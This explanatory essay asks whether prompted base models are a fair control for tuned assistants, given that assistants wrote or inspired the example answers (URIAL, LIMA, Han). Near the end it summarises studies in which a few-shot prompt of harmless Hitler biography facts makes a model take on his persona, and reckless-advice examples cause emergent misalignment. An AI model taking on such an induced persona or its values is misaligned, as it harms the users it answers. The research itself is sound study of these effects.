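# Example answers written by tuned assistants in prompts for base models

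## Why does it matter who wrote the example answers?

A large language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train an assistant like ChatGPT in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. During post-training, they turn the base model into a tuned assistant by training it further, on far less material, to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests.

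Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from tuning. To find out, they often put a few example questions and answers in the prompt of the assistant's base model and see how closely it matches the assistant. In some of the best-known studies, a tuned assistant wrote the example answers, or people wrote them in a tuned assistant's style, so the comparison may not cleanly separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

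### From base model to assistant

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version of post-training. The company wanted its base model GPT-3 to do what customers asked. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts that customers had submitted, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors also compared pairs of outputs and marked which they preferred. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model was InstructGPT. The whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, so OpenAI inferred that it could teach the model little that was new. The company suggested thinking of the procedure as one that "unlocks" abilities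 that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

An untuned model can surprise anyone who has only used assistants. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond by explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts a pattern as if the request were text on a random web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 might instead produce a string of phrases resembling the request. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) gave the likely reason, which is that web pages often list questions together without answering them, so a model trained on such pages may follow a question with more questions.

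A base model given only the question "Why do onions make you cry?" may continue with more questions, such as "Why does garlic smell?" and "Why do cut apples turn brown?" If the prompt instead starts with three other questions, each followed by its answer, and ends with the onion question, the most likely continuation is an answer about onions.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning: the model picks up the task from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues deliberately left the term neutral on whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from training, and much of the later argument depends on that question.

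### The prompted control

Han used the term "in-context alignment" for getting assistant-like behaviour out of a base model by prompting alone. Researchers can use the prompted base model as a control for the tuned assistant. Both have the same pretraining, so any remaining difference between them should come from post-training. The prompt is meant to make the comparison fair. Without it, the base model would lose many points for not treating the question as something to answer, which reveals little about what it learned in pretraining.

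Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, set three versions of one model side by side: the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with a bare question, the same base model with URIAL (the best-known in-context alignment prompt), and the tuned Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. On short controversial questions the average helpfulness scores were 2.21, 4.00 and 4.78. A convenient summary is the share of the gap closed:

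(prompted score − unprompted base score) ÷ (tuned score − unprompted base score) = (4.00 − 2.21) ÷ (4.78 − 2.21) ≈ 0.70

The same calculation gives 0.68 on a second set of open-ended questions. If we read this as dividing the credit between pretraining and post-training, about 70% of the improvement was already there after pretraining, and post-training added the other 30%. This reading relies on a premise from Lake and colleagues that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it.

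Other studies find a larger remaining gap between base and tuned models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on several base models, including GPT-4's, using the established benchmark MT-Bench, and the tuned versions scored higher in most cases. Comparisons between base and tuned models also show what post-training takes away. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how closely models match human behaviour in psychological experiments. Newer Qwen base models match it better than older ones, but the loss after post-training has grown. So the method is still in use, for questions quite different from the one that first made it popular.

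### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" for the idea that post-training adds little. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it which kinds of format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 questions with answers, without reinforcement learning, and asked people to compare its responses with those of commercial systems on 300 test prompts. People judged LIMA's response to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

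This is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to become a passable assistant. It is weaker evidence about what the examples contributed, because Zhou and colleagues chose and wrote all thousand of them to sound like a helpful AI assistant.

Prompting seemed to settle the matter more directly, because putting three examples in a prompt changes no weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced such a prompt, URIAL, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They reported that the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63 out of 5 with URIAL, against 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version, and took the result as further support for the hypothesis.

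The hypothesis has since drawn criticism, partly because nobody had said exactly what "knowledge" or "format" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with a length. Let T be a task, δ a target score on it, and θ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use those weights:

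C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

A prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples or a patch to the weights all count towards the length of such a program. The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced that length by several orders of magnitude.

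The split between pretraining and post-training also matters to the case for alignment by default. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues that AI systems are already coming to do what their users intend. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* traces such good behaviour to pretraining, with post-training selecting from norms that the model has absorbed from human writing. If post-training supplies more of the behaviour than the comparisons suggest, the case rests less on human writing in general and more on what particular developers chose to train for. How much pretraining supplies is an open question, but it is hard to doubt that it supplies something, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changes to the pretraining text improved base models' scores on alignment tests and left the models substantially better after post-training too.

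### A control with some of the treatment in it

If a tuned assistant wrote the example answers, the base model's prompt contains samples of what post-training produces, even though the model itself has had no post-training. The samples show how long an answer runs, how it opens, and which requests it refuses and in what words. The base model imitates them, and its score rises. A researcher who attributes the whole rise to pretraining overestimates the effect of pretraining and underestimates the effect of post-training by the same amount. The same problem arises in medical trials when patients in the control group take the drug being tested.

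The size of the error depends on how well the base model would have done with other examples. In the helpfulness scores from Lake and colleagues, the base model reached 4.00. If equally clear answers with no trace of an assistant had brought it to a hypothetical 3.50 instead, the share of the gap closed would drop from 70% to 50%, with no change to either model.

In one experiment, Han had GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, answer 9,716 questions. For each test question, Han put the most similar of these questions and their answers, about nine on average, in the prompt. GPT-4 then preferred the answers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to those of an older tuned OpenAI model 78.4% of the time, up from 11.4%. Llama 2 Chat of the same size reached 84.1%, so the prompt closed 92% of the gap between the base model and the chat model.

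One of the test requests asked for a brutal insult, with swearing. The prompted base models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, and one refusal included the words "I'm designed to assist and provide helpful information". Han found that two of the five closest questions in the pool invited offensive replies (one asked for a dirty joke), and ChatGPT had declined both. He conjectured that the base models gave mixed responses because the examples mixed refusals with ordinary answers. This is plausible, but he did not test it by removing the refusals. These outputs can't show whether pretraining alone makes a model refuse, because the prompt included ChatGPT's refusals.

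A defender of the method can fairly say that a page of examples teaches a base model almost no new abilities, because the model could not imitate a polite refusal or a numbered list unless it could already write one. The premise of Lake and colleagues is also about ability. But much of the interest lies in tendency, meaning what a model does when nobody has shown it what to do. Pretraining text contains refusals and insults, and a base model can produce either. A large part of post-training's purpose is to determine which one it produces, and an example answer can determine that instead.

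URIAL has only 1,011 tokens, far fewer than any post-training data set, but a short text can record the outcome of a long process. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say explicitly that they measure the length of the finished program and leave out the procedure that generated it. A prompt distilled from a tuned assistant therefore scores the same on their measure as one of equal length by someone who had never seen an assistant. Length alone is the right measure for their purpose, which is to find how much information it takes to adapt a model, but the origin of the prompt also matters when dividing credit between pretraining and post-training.

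### Three kinds of authorship

Example answers fall into three groups by origin. Assistant-written answers come from a tuned assistant. Assistant-styled answers come from people who deliberately try to sound like one. Assistant-free answers come from people or older models that had no tuned assistant's output to imitate. Here is the onion question again, with an invented answer in the style of each group.

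| Kind | Answer to "Why do onions make you cry?" |
|---|---|
| Assistant-written | Great question! Onions make you cry because cutting them releases a gas that irritates your eyes. Here's how it works: 1. Cell damage: Slicing breaks the onion's cells and releases enzymes. 2. Gas formation: These enzymes help to produce an irritating sulfur compound. 3. Tears: Your eyes water to wash the irritant away. To reduce tears, try chilling the onion first. I hope this helps! |
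| Assistant-styled | Hello! Lots of people tear up when they chop onions. There are a few steps involved: 1. Cutting the onion lets out a gas. 2. The gas stings when it reaches your eyes. 3. Your eyes make tears to rinse it off. A sharp knife and an open window can help. Happy cooking! |
| Assistant-free | It's the gas that comes off when you cut into them. Stings, so your eyes water. My mother swore by holding a match between her teeth, which never did a thing for me. Sharp knife, and leave the root end till last. |

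The assistant-written and assistant-styled answers look much alike, as they should, but they may differ in less obvious habits. A person copying an assistant reproduces the habits they have noticed, such as the greeting and the numbered list. An assistant's own answer also includes any habits that nobody has noticed. The assistant-free answer has most of the same facts but almost none of the assistant's style.

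Real examples are not always so easy to classify. Lake and colleagues usefully separate "human written" example answers from answers by the tuned model under study, but "human written" covers both people imitating an assistant and people who have never encountered one. *LIMA* includes both kinds. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 assistant-styled answers themselves, in a uniform tone suited to an AI assistant, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Another 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, where people were writing for one another. But Zhou and colleagues kept only answers that fitted the style they wanted, and dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or used the first person. The assistant-free onion answer above would have failed both tests. Selection can therefore give a set of examples an assistant's manner even when no assistant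 or imitator wrote them.

Assistant-free answers also clean up only the prompt: a base model whose pretraining text includes conversations with ChatGPT has met the assistant's manner already.

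## Who wrote the example answers in the published prompts?

In the best-known studies of in-context alignment, which date from 2023 and 2024, almost all the example answers are assistant-written or assistant-styled. Some researchers had ChatGPT or GPT-4 write the answers. Others used URIAL's answers, which its designers modelled on those two assistants. (A prompt that Anthropic wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, is an exception.)

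### Answers from ChatGPT

Han took his questions from Open Assistant, an open project to build a chat assistant. *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's data set as crowd-sourced from people, so Han could have used human answers. He replaced the original answers with GPT-3.5-turbo's because he wanted to weaken the original data's pattern of conversations with several turns, and because ChatGPT's answers would have a more consistent style. A consistent style is one of the main effects of post-training, so Han chose the answers partly for something that post-training had produced.

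Han's prompt had no rules about tone, format or safety, so anything the base model learned from it about an assistant's manner came from ChatGPT's answers. A search model picked similar questions for each prompt, and Han put the closest match last. He labeled each answer an "example answer", left out any example longer than 500 tokens, and kept the total under 3,000 tokens.

These examples raised the 13-billion-parameter base model's win rate against the older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, from 11.4% to 78.4%. When Han picked examples from the pool at random instead, it was 62.9%. About 77% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding similar questions:

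(62.9 − 11.4) ÷ (78.4 − 11.4) ≈ 0.77

Even the random examples all paired a question with an answer written by ChatGPT. Han's results can't show whether the question-and-answer format or ChatGPT's authorship helped more, because he tried no answers by another author. He left testing the original Open Assistant answers for future work.

The volunteers' answers could apparently also produce a decent assistant. Another team had made Guanaco, one of the models in his comparison, by fine-tuning LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on about 9,000 Open Assistant examples, and its 13-billion-parameter version beat text-davinci-003 76.9% of the time. But Guanaco learned from the answers by fine-tuning and started from an older base model, so it is a poor substitute for the missing experiment. It is also not certain that the answers were assistant-free, since the volunteers wrote them for a project to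 build a chat assistant.

The prompted base model did less well against ChatGPT itself. It won or drew 38.0% of comparisons, compared with 58.0% for the tuned Llama 2 Chat of the same size and 53.7% for the 70-billion-parameter base model with the same kind of prompt. Han's examples, about nine answers from ChatGPT, brought the base model much closer to an assistant but did not make it ChatGPT's equal.

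Han chose ChatGPT for its style, but the example answers it wrote included refusals. He only later found the two refusals behind the base models' mixed responses to the insult request. ChatGPT had refused the dirty joke and a request to list the materials and steps needed to curse someone. The next three requests were harmless, such as one for replies only in meows, and got ordinary answers. Han thought that a larger pool with finer distinctions might make the responses more consistent. That might work, but if ChatGPT also wrote the larger pool, the base model would copy, in more detail, ChatGPT's judgement about what to refuse.

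### What tuning changes, token by token

Lin and colleagues first measured how tuning changes a model's choice of words, then used the findings to design URIAL and its examples.

They gave a question to the tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and recorded its answer, taking the most probable token at each step. Then they went back through the answer one position at a time. At each position they gave the untuned Llama-2-7b the question and the answer so far, and looked at how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen next. If q is the question and o₁, o₂, … are the tokens of the tuned model's answer, the base rank at position t is

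η_t = rank of o_t under P_base( · | q, o₁, …, o_{t−1})

where P_base is the base model's probability for each possible next token. At rank 1, the two models have the same first choice, and Lin and colleagues call the position unshifted. They call ranks 2 and 3 marginal, and anything lower shifted.

One of their examples is an answer about who created Superman. After the words "two American comic book", the tuned model's most likely next word was "artists", with a probability of 48%. The base model gave "writers" 58%, the beginning of a word such as "creators" 16%, and "artists" 13%. The position is marginal because "artists" ranked third in the base model.

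Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the rest concerned style or safety. They included "Hello" and "Thank" at the start of an answer, "Here" and "1" at the start of a list, "However", "sorry" and "cannot" in refusals, and "Remember" before closing advice. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer. From about the fifth token on, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues got similar results for two other pairs of base and tuned models, and took the findings as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

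The word-by-word evidence supports the part of the hypothesis about knowledge. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's at "Chihuahua" and at most of the facts about its size. But this measurement, like Han's prompts, has the base model read a tuned assistant's writing first. Before it ranked the word "artists", for example, it had read "Thank you for asking!" and most of a sentence by the tuned model. The 77.7% figure is how often the two models agree once the assistant has started the answer, and a base model alone may never start it that way. Lin and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, since it means that a suitable opening is enough to bring out what the base model knows.

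Some agreement is also unavoidable, because much of any fluent text is easy to predict. Tokens are often pieces of words, and after "Jerry Sie" in an answer about Superman, the next token is almost certainly "gel". Lin and colleagues do not report how often the base model's top prediction matches the next token in answers that people wrote, which would be a useful comparison.

The percentages also count every token equally, but a few changed tokens can change behaviour a lot. In an answer of 250 tokens, 7.8% is about 20 tokens. If one of them is the "cannot" in the first sentence, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer, and the tokens after it will naturally fit that refusal.

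### Writing the changes into the prompt

URIAL stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment", and "restyled" refers to the example answers. Lin and colleagues had found that when they prompted a base model with plain answers, people often disliked its responses even if the facts were right. They thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave better structured, more engaging and more polite responses. They also noticed that these assistants often wrote lists, which they said was presumably because the assistants' reward models had learned from human feedback. They then put this habit, which they attributed to post-training, in the base model's prompt.

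In their example about renewable energy, a plain answer would list solar energy, wind energy and so on. URIAL's restyled answer opens with a greeting and an assurance of help, describes five energy sources in a numbered list, and ends with a summary and an offer to answer more questions. Lin and colleagues deliberately formatted each item as a topic, a colon and details. In a second example, the user is a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the answer has the same structure with six techniques.

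The third user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues wanted more than a one-line refusal, so the answer expresses sympathy, refuses the request, suggests talking to someone or going to the police, and warns against violence.

They also say they deliberately included the kind of stylistic tokens their comparison had identified, and the finished prompt contains several. "Hello" opens two of the three answers. The refusal has "sorry", "However" and "cannot" within its first three sentences. "Here are some" introduces the detective's list, and "Remember" begins the closing advice in two answers. The two models differ most at the start of an answer, so a prompt that supplies the opening words helps where the base model is least likely to produce an assistant's words unaided.

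This makes URIAL an awkward control when people use its scores to decide how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining. Lin and colleagues measured what tuning changes, wrote some of those changes into the base model's prompt, and then found that the prompted base model scored about as well as tuned ones. The control therefore already included part of the effect of tuning. There is nothing wrong with this as a practical method. They wanted to know how good an assistant one could make without tuning, and copying a good assistant is a sensible way to make one.

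Some of URIAL's results are also hard to attribute to whoever wrote its examples. When asked whether the company Facebook had changed its name, the Mistral-7B base model with URIAL correctly answered that it was now Meta, while Mistral's own tuned version answered that the name had not changed. None of the three examples mentions Facebook, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining. This is only one case, but in cases like it, borrowed style doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

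### Who wrote URIAL's answers and rules?

Lake and colleagues reprint URIAL's prompt and call its answers "human written". Huang, Li and colleagues say in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) that the prompt's rules and examples are manually designed. Both descriptions are consistent with what Lin and colleagues say about their sources, but a reader who saw only the word "human" could easily assume that no assistant had influenced the answers.

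People may not have written every word of the answers. Lin and colleagues say that they curated, tailored and crafted them. This most naturally means that they wrote the answers, but it could also mean that they edited a model's draft, and they don't say whether they did. The safest classification is therefore assistant-styled. If a model wrote the first draft, the answers would be closer to assistant-written, and the objection to using them as a control would be stronger.

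The rules come even more directly from a tuned assistant, since Lin and colleagues adapted them from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat, the instructions that come before a conversation. Both texts require the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and both forbid content that is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", in that order. Lin and colleagues added "fake" to the list, asked for detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone, and explicitly allowed the assistant to refuse to discuss some controversial topics. They dropped the instructions to explain what is wrong with a nonsensical question and to avoid giving false information when the answer is unknown.

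Huang and colleagues later replaced URIAL's rules with Llama-2-chat's system prompt, and the scores changed little. But one text was adapted from the other, so this result is weak evidence about how rules from a different source would affect the scores.

AI2, the institute behind URIAL, has released several versions of the prompt, including ones with one, three and eight examples, one with a different set of three, and one with only rules. The eight-example version adds examples on mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and another safety question. AI2 now recommends two later versions, labelled "no refusal" and "safer". Huang and colleagues used the "safer" version, while Lake and colleagues reprint a prompt that matches the original. A researcher who reports how often a base model refuses requests with URIAL needs to say which version they used, because the prompt's designers have already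 chosen whether its examples teach the model to refuse.

### The data sets behind other examples

Researchers who need more than a few examples usually take them from data sets made for fine-tuning, and it is easy to lose track of who wrote the answers in them. Lin and colleagues say that the answers in Alpaca, one of the best-known sets, came from ChatGPT. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, who created the set, name text-davinci-003 instead (*Alpaca*, 2023). They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used them as examples in prompts for that model, which generated 52,000 more for less than $500.

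Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT are both tuned assistants, so an assistant wrote Alpaca's answers in either case. Taori and colleagues note that a model trained on Alpaca typically gives shorter answers than ChatGPT, as text-davinci-003 does. Lin and colleagues mention Alpaca, along with an older collection called Flan, as a typical source of the plain answers they wanted to improve on. If the plain answers come from Alpaca, the comparison between plain and restyled examples is between an earlier assistant's style and a later one's. It provides little evidence of what would happen without any assistant's style.

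An untuned model could have written Alpaca's answers. Taori and colleagues adapted self-instruct, a method that originally used the untuned GPT-3 to generate both instructions and answers. Data generated that way is closer to assistant-free, though presumably of lower quality. Kaur and colleagues used a second version, also called Alpaca, in which GPT-4 had rewritten the answers, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which assistant a study's examples resemble.

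UltraChat is a set of 1.5 million conversations that Kaur and colleagues describe as synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. That model was probably tuned, since a base model seldom keeps up a conversation unaided. Lin and colleagues combined UltraChat with open-instruct, another instruction dataset, and kept about 800,000 question-answer pairs with longer answers. They used their own version of Han's method as a baseline for URIAL, searching this pool for questions similar to each test question.

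In Instruct-SkillMix, a tuned assistant also wrote the questions. Kaur and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for topics that users might bring up, then for the types of question they might ask and the skills needed to answer them. They repeatedly picked two skills and a question type at random, and had GPT-4-Turbo write a question that required both skills, along with a good answer. Producing 4,000 pairs cost less than $600. People contributed only a few short prompts. Kaur and colleagues compare fine-tuning on such data to imitation learning with a stronger model as the teacher.

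Questions written by an assistant can call for the kind of answer an assistant would give. In one Instruct-SkillMix question, an English teacher asks for detailed ways to build critical thinking into a unit on American literature, with concrete examples and expected learning outcomes. That question is hard to answer well without headings or a list. A question like "Why do onions make you cry?" can be answered in far more ways. Replacing only the answers in a data set with assistant-written questions would leave some of the assistant's influence in the prompt.

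### Combining prompts and authors

Later researchers mostly built on URIAL, so their prompts often have more than one author. Lake and colleagues kept URIAL's questions in one prompt but replaced the answers with ones from the tuned model they wanted to imitate, either Llama 2 Chat or Mistral Instruct. In one condition, they also gave the base model GPT-4's summary of the tuned model's answer to the test question. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer URIAL's three questions.

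*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* combines the most sources. Its researchers kept URIAL's rules and filled the prompt with examples from Instruct-SkillMix, sometimes alongside URIAL's. They also tried Evol-Instruct, a data set from the makers of the WizardLM model, but do not say who wrote its answers. For tests with a follow-up question, they had GPT-4o add a second question and answer to the examples, including URIAL's three. In this version of URIAL, only the first question and answer in each example are by Lin and colleagues.

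In another experiment, they also used a model to help choose the examples. They took 100 candidates that a version of GPT-4-Turbo had written for Instruct-SkillMix, added each in turn to URIAL, and measured the base model's score on MT-Bench, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They kept the candidate that scored best, then repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth example.

The table sets out the authorship of the main prompts.

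| Study and prompt | Author of questions | Author of answers | Author of rules | Kind of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han | Open Assistant volunteers | GPT-3.5-turbo | No rules | Assistant-written |
| Lin and colleagues, URIAL | The researchers | The researchers, modelled on ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The researchers, adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt | Assistant-styled |
| Lin and colleagues, retrieved examples | UltraChat and open-instruct | A model for UltraChat; various for open-instruct | No rules | Assistant-written, at least in part |
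| Lake and colleagues, URIAL with new answers | As in URIAL | Llama 2 Chat or Mistral Instruct | As in URIAL | Assistant-written |
| Huang and colleagues, URIAL with new answers | As in URIAL | GPT-4 | As in URIAL, or Llama-2-chat's system prompt | Assistant-written |
| *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Instruct-SkillMix examples | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | As in URIAL | Assistant-written |
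| Same study, two-turn URIAL | As in URIAL, then GPT-4o | As in URIAL, then GPT-4o | As in URIAL | Assistant-styled, then assistant-written |
| Same study, Evol-Instruct examples | Evol-Instruct | Not named | As in URIAL | Unclear |

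## How can a few example answers carry post-training into an untuned model?

A base model tends to continue a text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it. When a prompt opens with a few example answers, features such as politeness, numbered points and a refusal are clues to what kind of writer that probably is. If a tuned assistant wrote the answers, or someone imitating one did, the continuation will tend to read like an assistant's too. The examples do this without changing the model's weights, so they don't train it in the ordinary sense.

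### Inferring the writer

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced this behaviour to pretraining. Most documents are coherent from beginning to end, so a model predicts later words better if it infers early what unites them. Xie and colleagues call that hidden property a latent concept, and argue that the model uses the same skill on a prompt to infer the concept that the examples share. They also built a small artificial data set with this kind of coherence, and networks trained on it learned from examples in their prompts.

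A latent concept can be a topic or a task, but the one that matters here is the kind of writer. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives the model's prediction as an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one. With kinds of writer, w, in place of concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_w p(answer | question, w) × p(w | prompt)

Bayes' rule then determines how the examples change the weights. For two writers, A and B:

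log [p(A | examples) ÷ p(B | examples)] = log [p(A) ÷ p(B)] + Σ_i log [p(answer_i | question_i, A) ÷ p(answer_i | question_i, B)]

The first term on the right is the log of the prior odds, or how likely A is compared with B before the model has read any examples. Each example adds the log of the probability that A would give that answer divided by the probability that B would.

Suppose the example answers could come from either an assistant that greets people, writes lists and refuses harmful requests, or a forum regular who answers anything. To use invented numbers, let the prior odds be 100 to 1 against the assistant. The first two examples answer harmless questions with a greeting and a list, and each is 10 times as likely to come from the assistant as from the forum regular. The third refuses a harmful request and is 20 times as likely to come from the assistant. Multiplying the prior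 odds by these ratios gives 1/100 × 10 × 10 × 20 = 20, or odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the assistant.

If the third answer contained no refusal, only some advice to talk to a friend, which either writer might give, it would add nothing. The sum would then be 0, and A and B would be equally likely to be the writer. If A refuses 90% of harmful requests and B refuses 5%, the chance of a refusal on the next harmful request would be the average of the two, 47.5%.

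| Prompt (invented numbers) | Odds of A to B | Chance of refusing the next harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1 to 100 | 6% |
| Three examples, refusal removed | 1 to 1 | 48% |
| Three examples, refusal kept | 20 to 1 | 86% |

Even with the refusal removed from the examples, the chance of a refusal is still eight times what it was with no examples. The greeting and the lists raise it, because the only candidate who writes that way also refuses. Adding a third candidate who is as polite and as rare as A but refuses no more often than B lowers the chance from 48% to 33% when the examples contain no refusal, and from 86% to 82% when they include one. How much a polite manner raises the chance of a refusal therefore depends on how often polite writers refuse in the pretraining text. Deleting the refusals from an assistant's answers may not remove all of the assistant's influence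 on refusing.

The formula is an idealisation. It treats the answers as independent once the writer is known, so their order shouldn't matter, but the networks that Xie and colleagues trained were sensitive to order and sometimes did better with no examples. The formula describes only how a model's probabilities change, not whether the model deliberates over who wrote the answers.

Every writer in the sum comes from pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says more generally that a model learns its concepts during pretraining and that prompts evoke them. In the formula, a writer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the examples are, so the examples can only select or blend writers that already have some probability.

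Post-training may do much the same thing. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the persona selection model, in which Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AIs, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, pretraining deserves credit for the character behind a prompted base model's good behaviour. But post-training's main contribution would be selecting that character, and example answers from a tuned assistant already select it for the base model.

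### Manner, policy and identity

Example answers pass on style and formatting most easily. If a prompt contains three answers with a greeting and a numbered list, the base model only has to repeat the pattern. These features are visible in the prompt, and a researcher can edit them out.

A policy is a way of handling a whole class of requests, such as refusing offensive ones. A policy has a broader effect than manner because the model applies it to requests the examples never mentioned. ChatGPT's refusals in Han's prompts were responses to other requests, but they may have led his base models to refuse to write an insult.

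If the model infers from the examples that a particular person is writing, it may also behave in ways that none of them show. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in 2026 with short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life. Each answer was harmless and none named him. In one, the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. The researchers put different numbers of these facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, then asked it for its name and other personal details. In separate conversations they asked unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

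The model identified as Hitler half the time when given about six facts about him and consistently when given about ten, by which point its average alignment score had fallen from about 92 to 53. The facts included his favourite music and daily habits but no political or ethical views, so the model must have drawn those views from what it already associated with him.

The size of the drop depends on the questions. Those five were good at revealing a change of persona, and on a broader set of 38 the average fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, scoring 70 to 80 even with many more facts. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds produced essentially no change of persona, although other researchers had changed models' personas by fine-tuning on the same data. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can evoke a persona only if pretraining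 has made that persona coherent and familiar, which fits the idea that examples select from existing candidates.

The assistant is a persona too, and another of their experiments used examples to bring it back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as one explaining that an AI has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two passes through the training data, these answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes they recovered only 14%. Berczi and colleagues explain this by putting prompts and fine-tuning on one scale:

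log odds of a persona = prior + change from fine-tuning + change from the prompt

This is the closest parallel to what an assistant's answers might do in a prompted control, since harmless remarks about glasses changed the answers to questions about values. But post-training had already given both Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and GPT-4.1 a strong assistant persona, which the Hitler facts had to overcome and the remarks about glasses could revive. A base model has no such default, so it might adopt a new persona after fewer examples. That persona might also be less stable, or the model might adopt fewer of its values. The experiment would have to be repeated on base models to find out.

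Related work on emergent misalignment, in which a model picks up one narrow bad habit and then behaves badly on unrelated questions, also uses tuned models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a Gemini model eight examples of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as an assistant's answers for the model to continue.

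The format mattered because it implied what the model should do next. Questions and answers labelled as bad examples had no effect, while telling the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate for financial advice from 0% to 68%. Several other models, both commercial and openly available, showed no difference between the two formats. Still, a prompted control presents its examples much as the Gemini prompt presented the assistant's answers, as a series of answered questions followed by a new question with a space for the answer.

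Authorship may matter separately from content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from certain human-written documents reliably caused emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. The pairs differed from the documents in both structure and phrasing, and Vetter and colleagues do not claim to know which was responsible. A fair test of authorship would keep the question-and-answer structure and change only the writer.

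### Moving a prompt into the weights

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a given prompt as it did with it. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) describes Anthropic's prompt as fourteen conversations between a person and an assistant who always behaves as the developers want.

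The procedure starts with two copies of one model. The first copy reads the prompt, C, followed by some other text, X, and gives a probability for every possible next token. The second copy reads X alone. Training adjusts the second copy's weights until its probabilities come close to the first copy's, by reducing

loss(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match. At that point developers can throw the prompt away and keep the behaviour.

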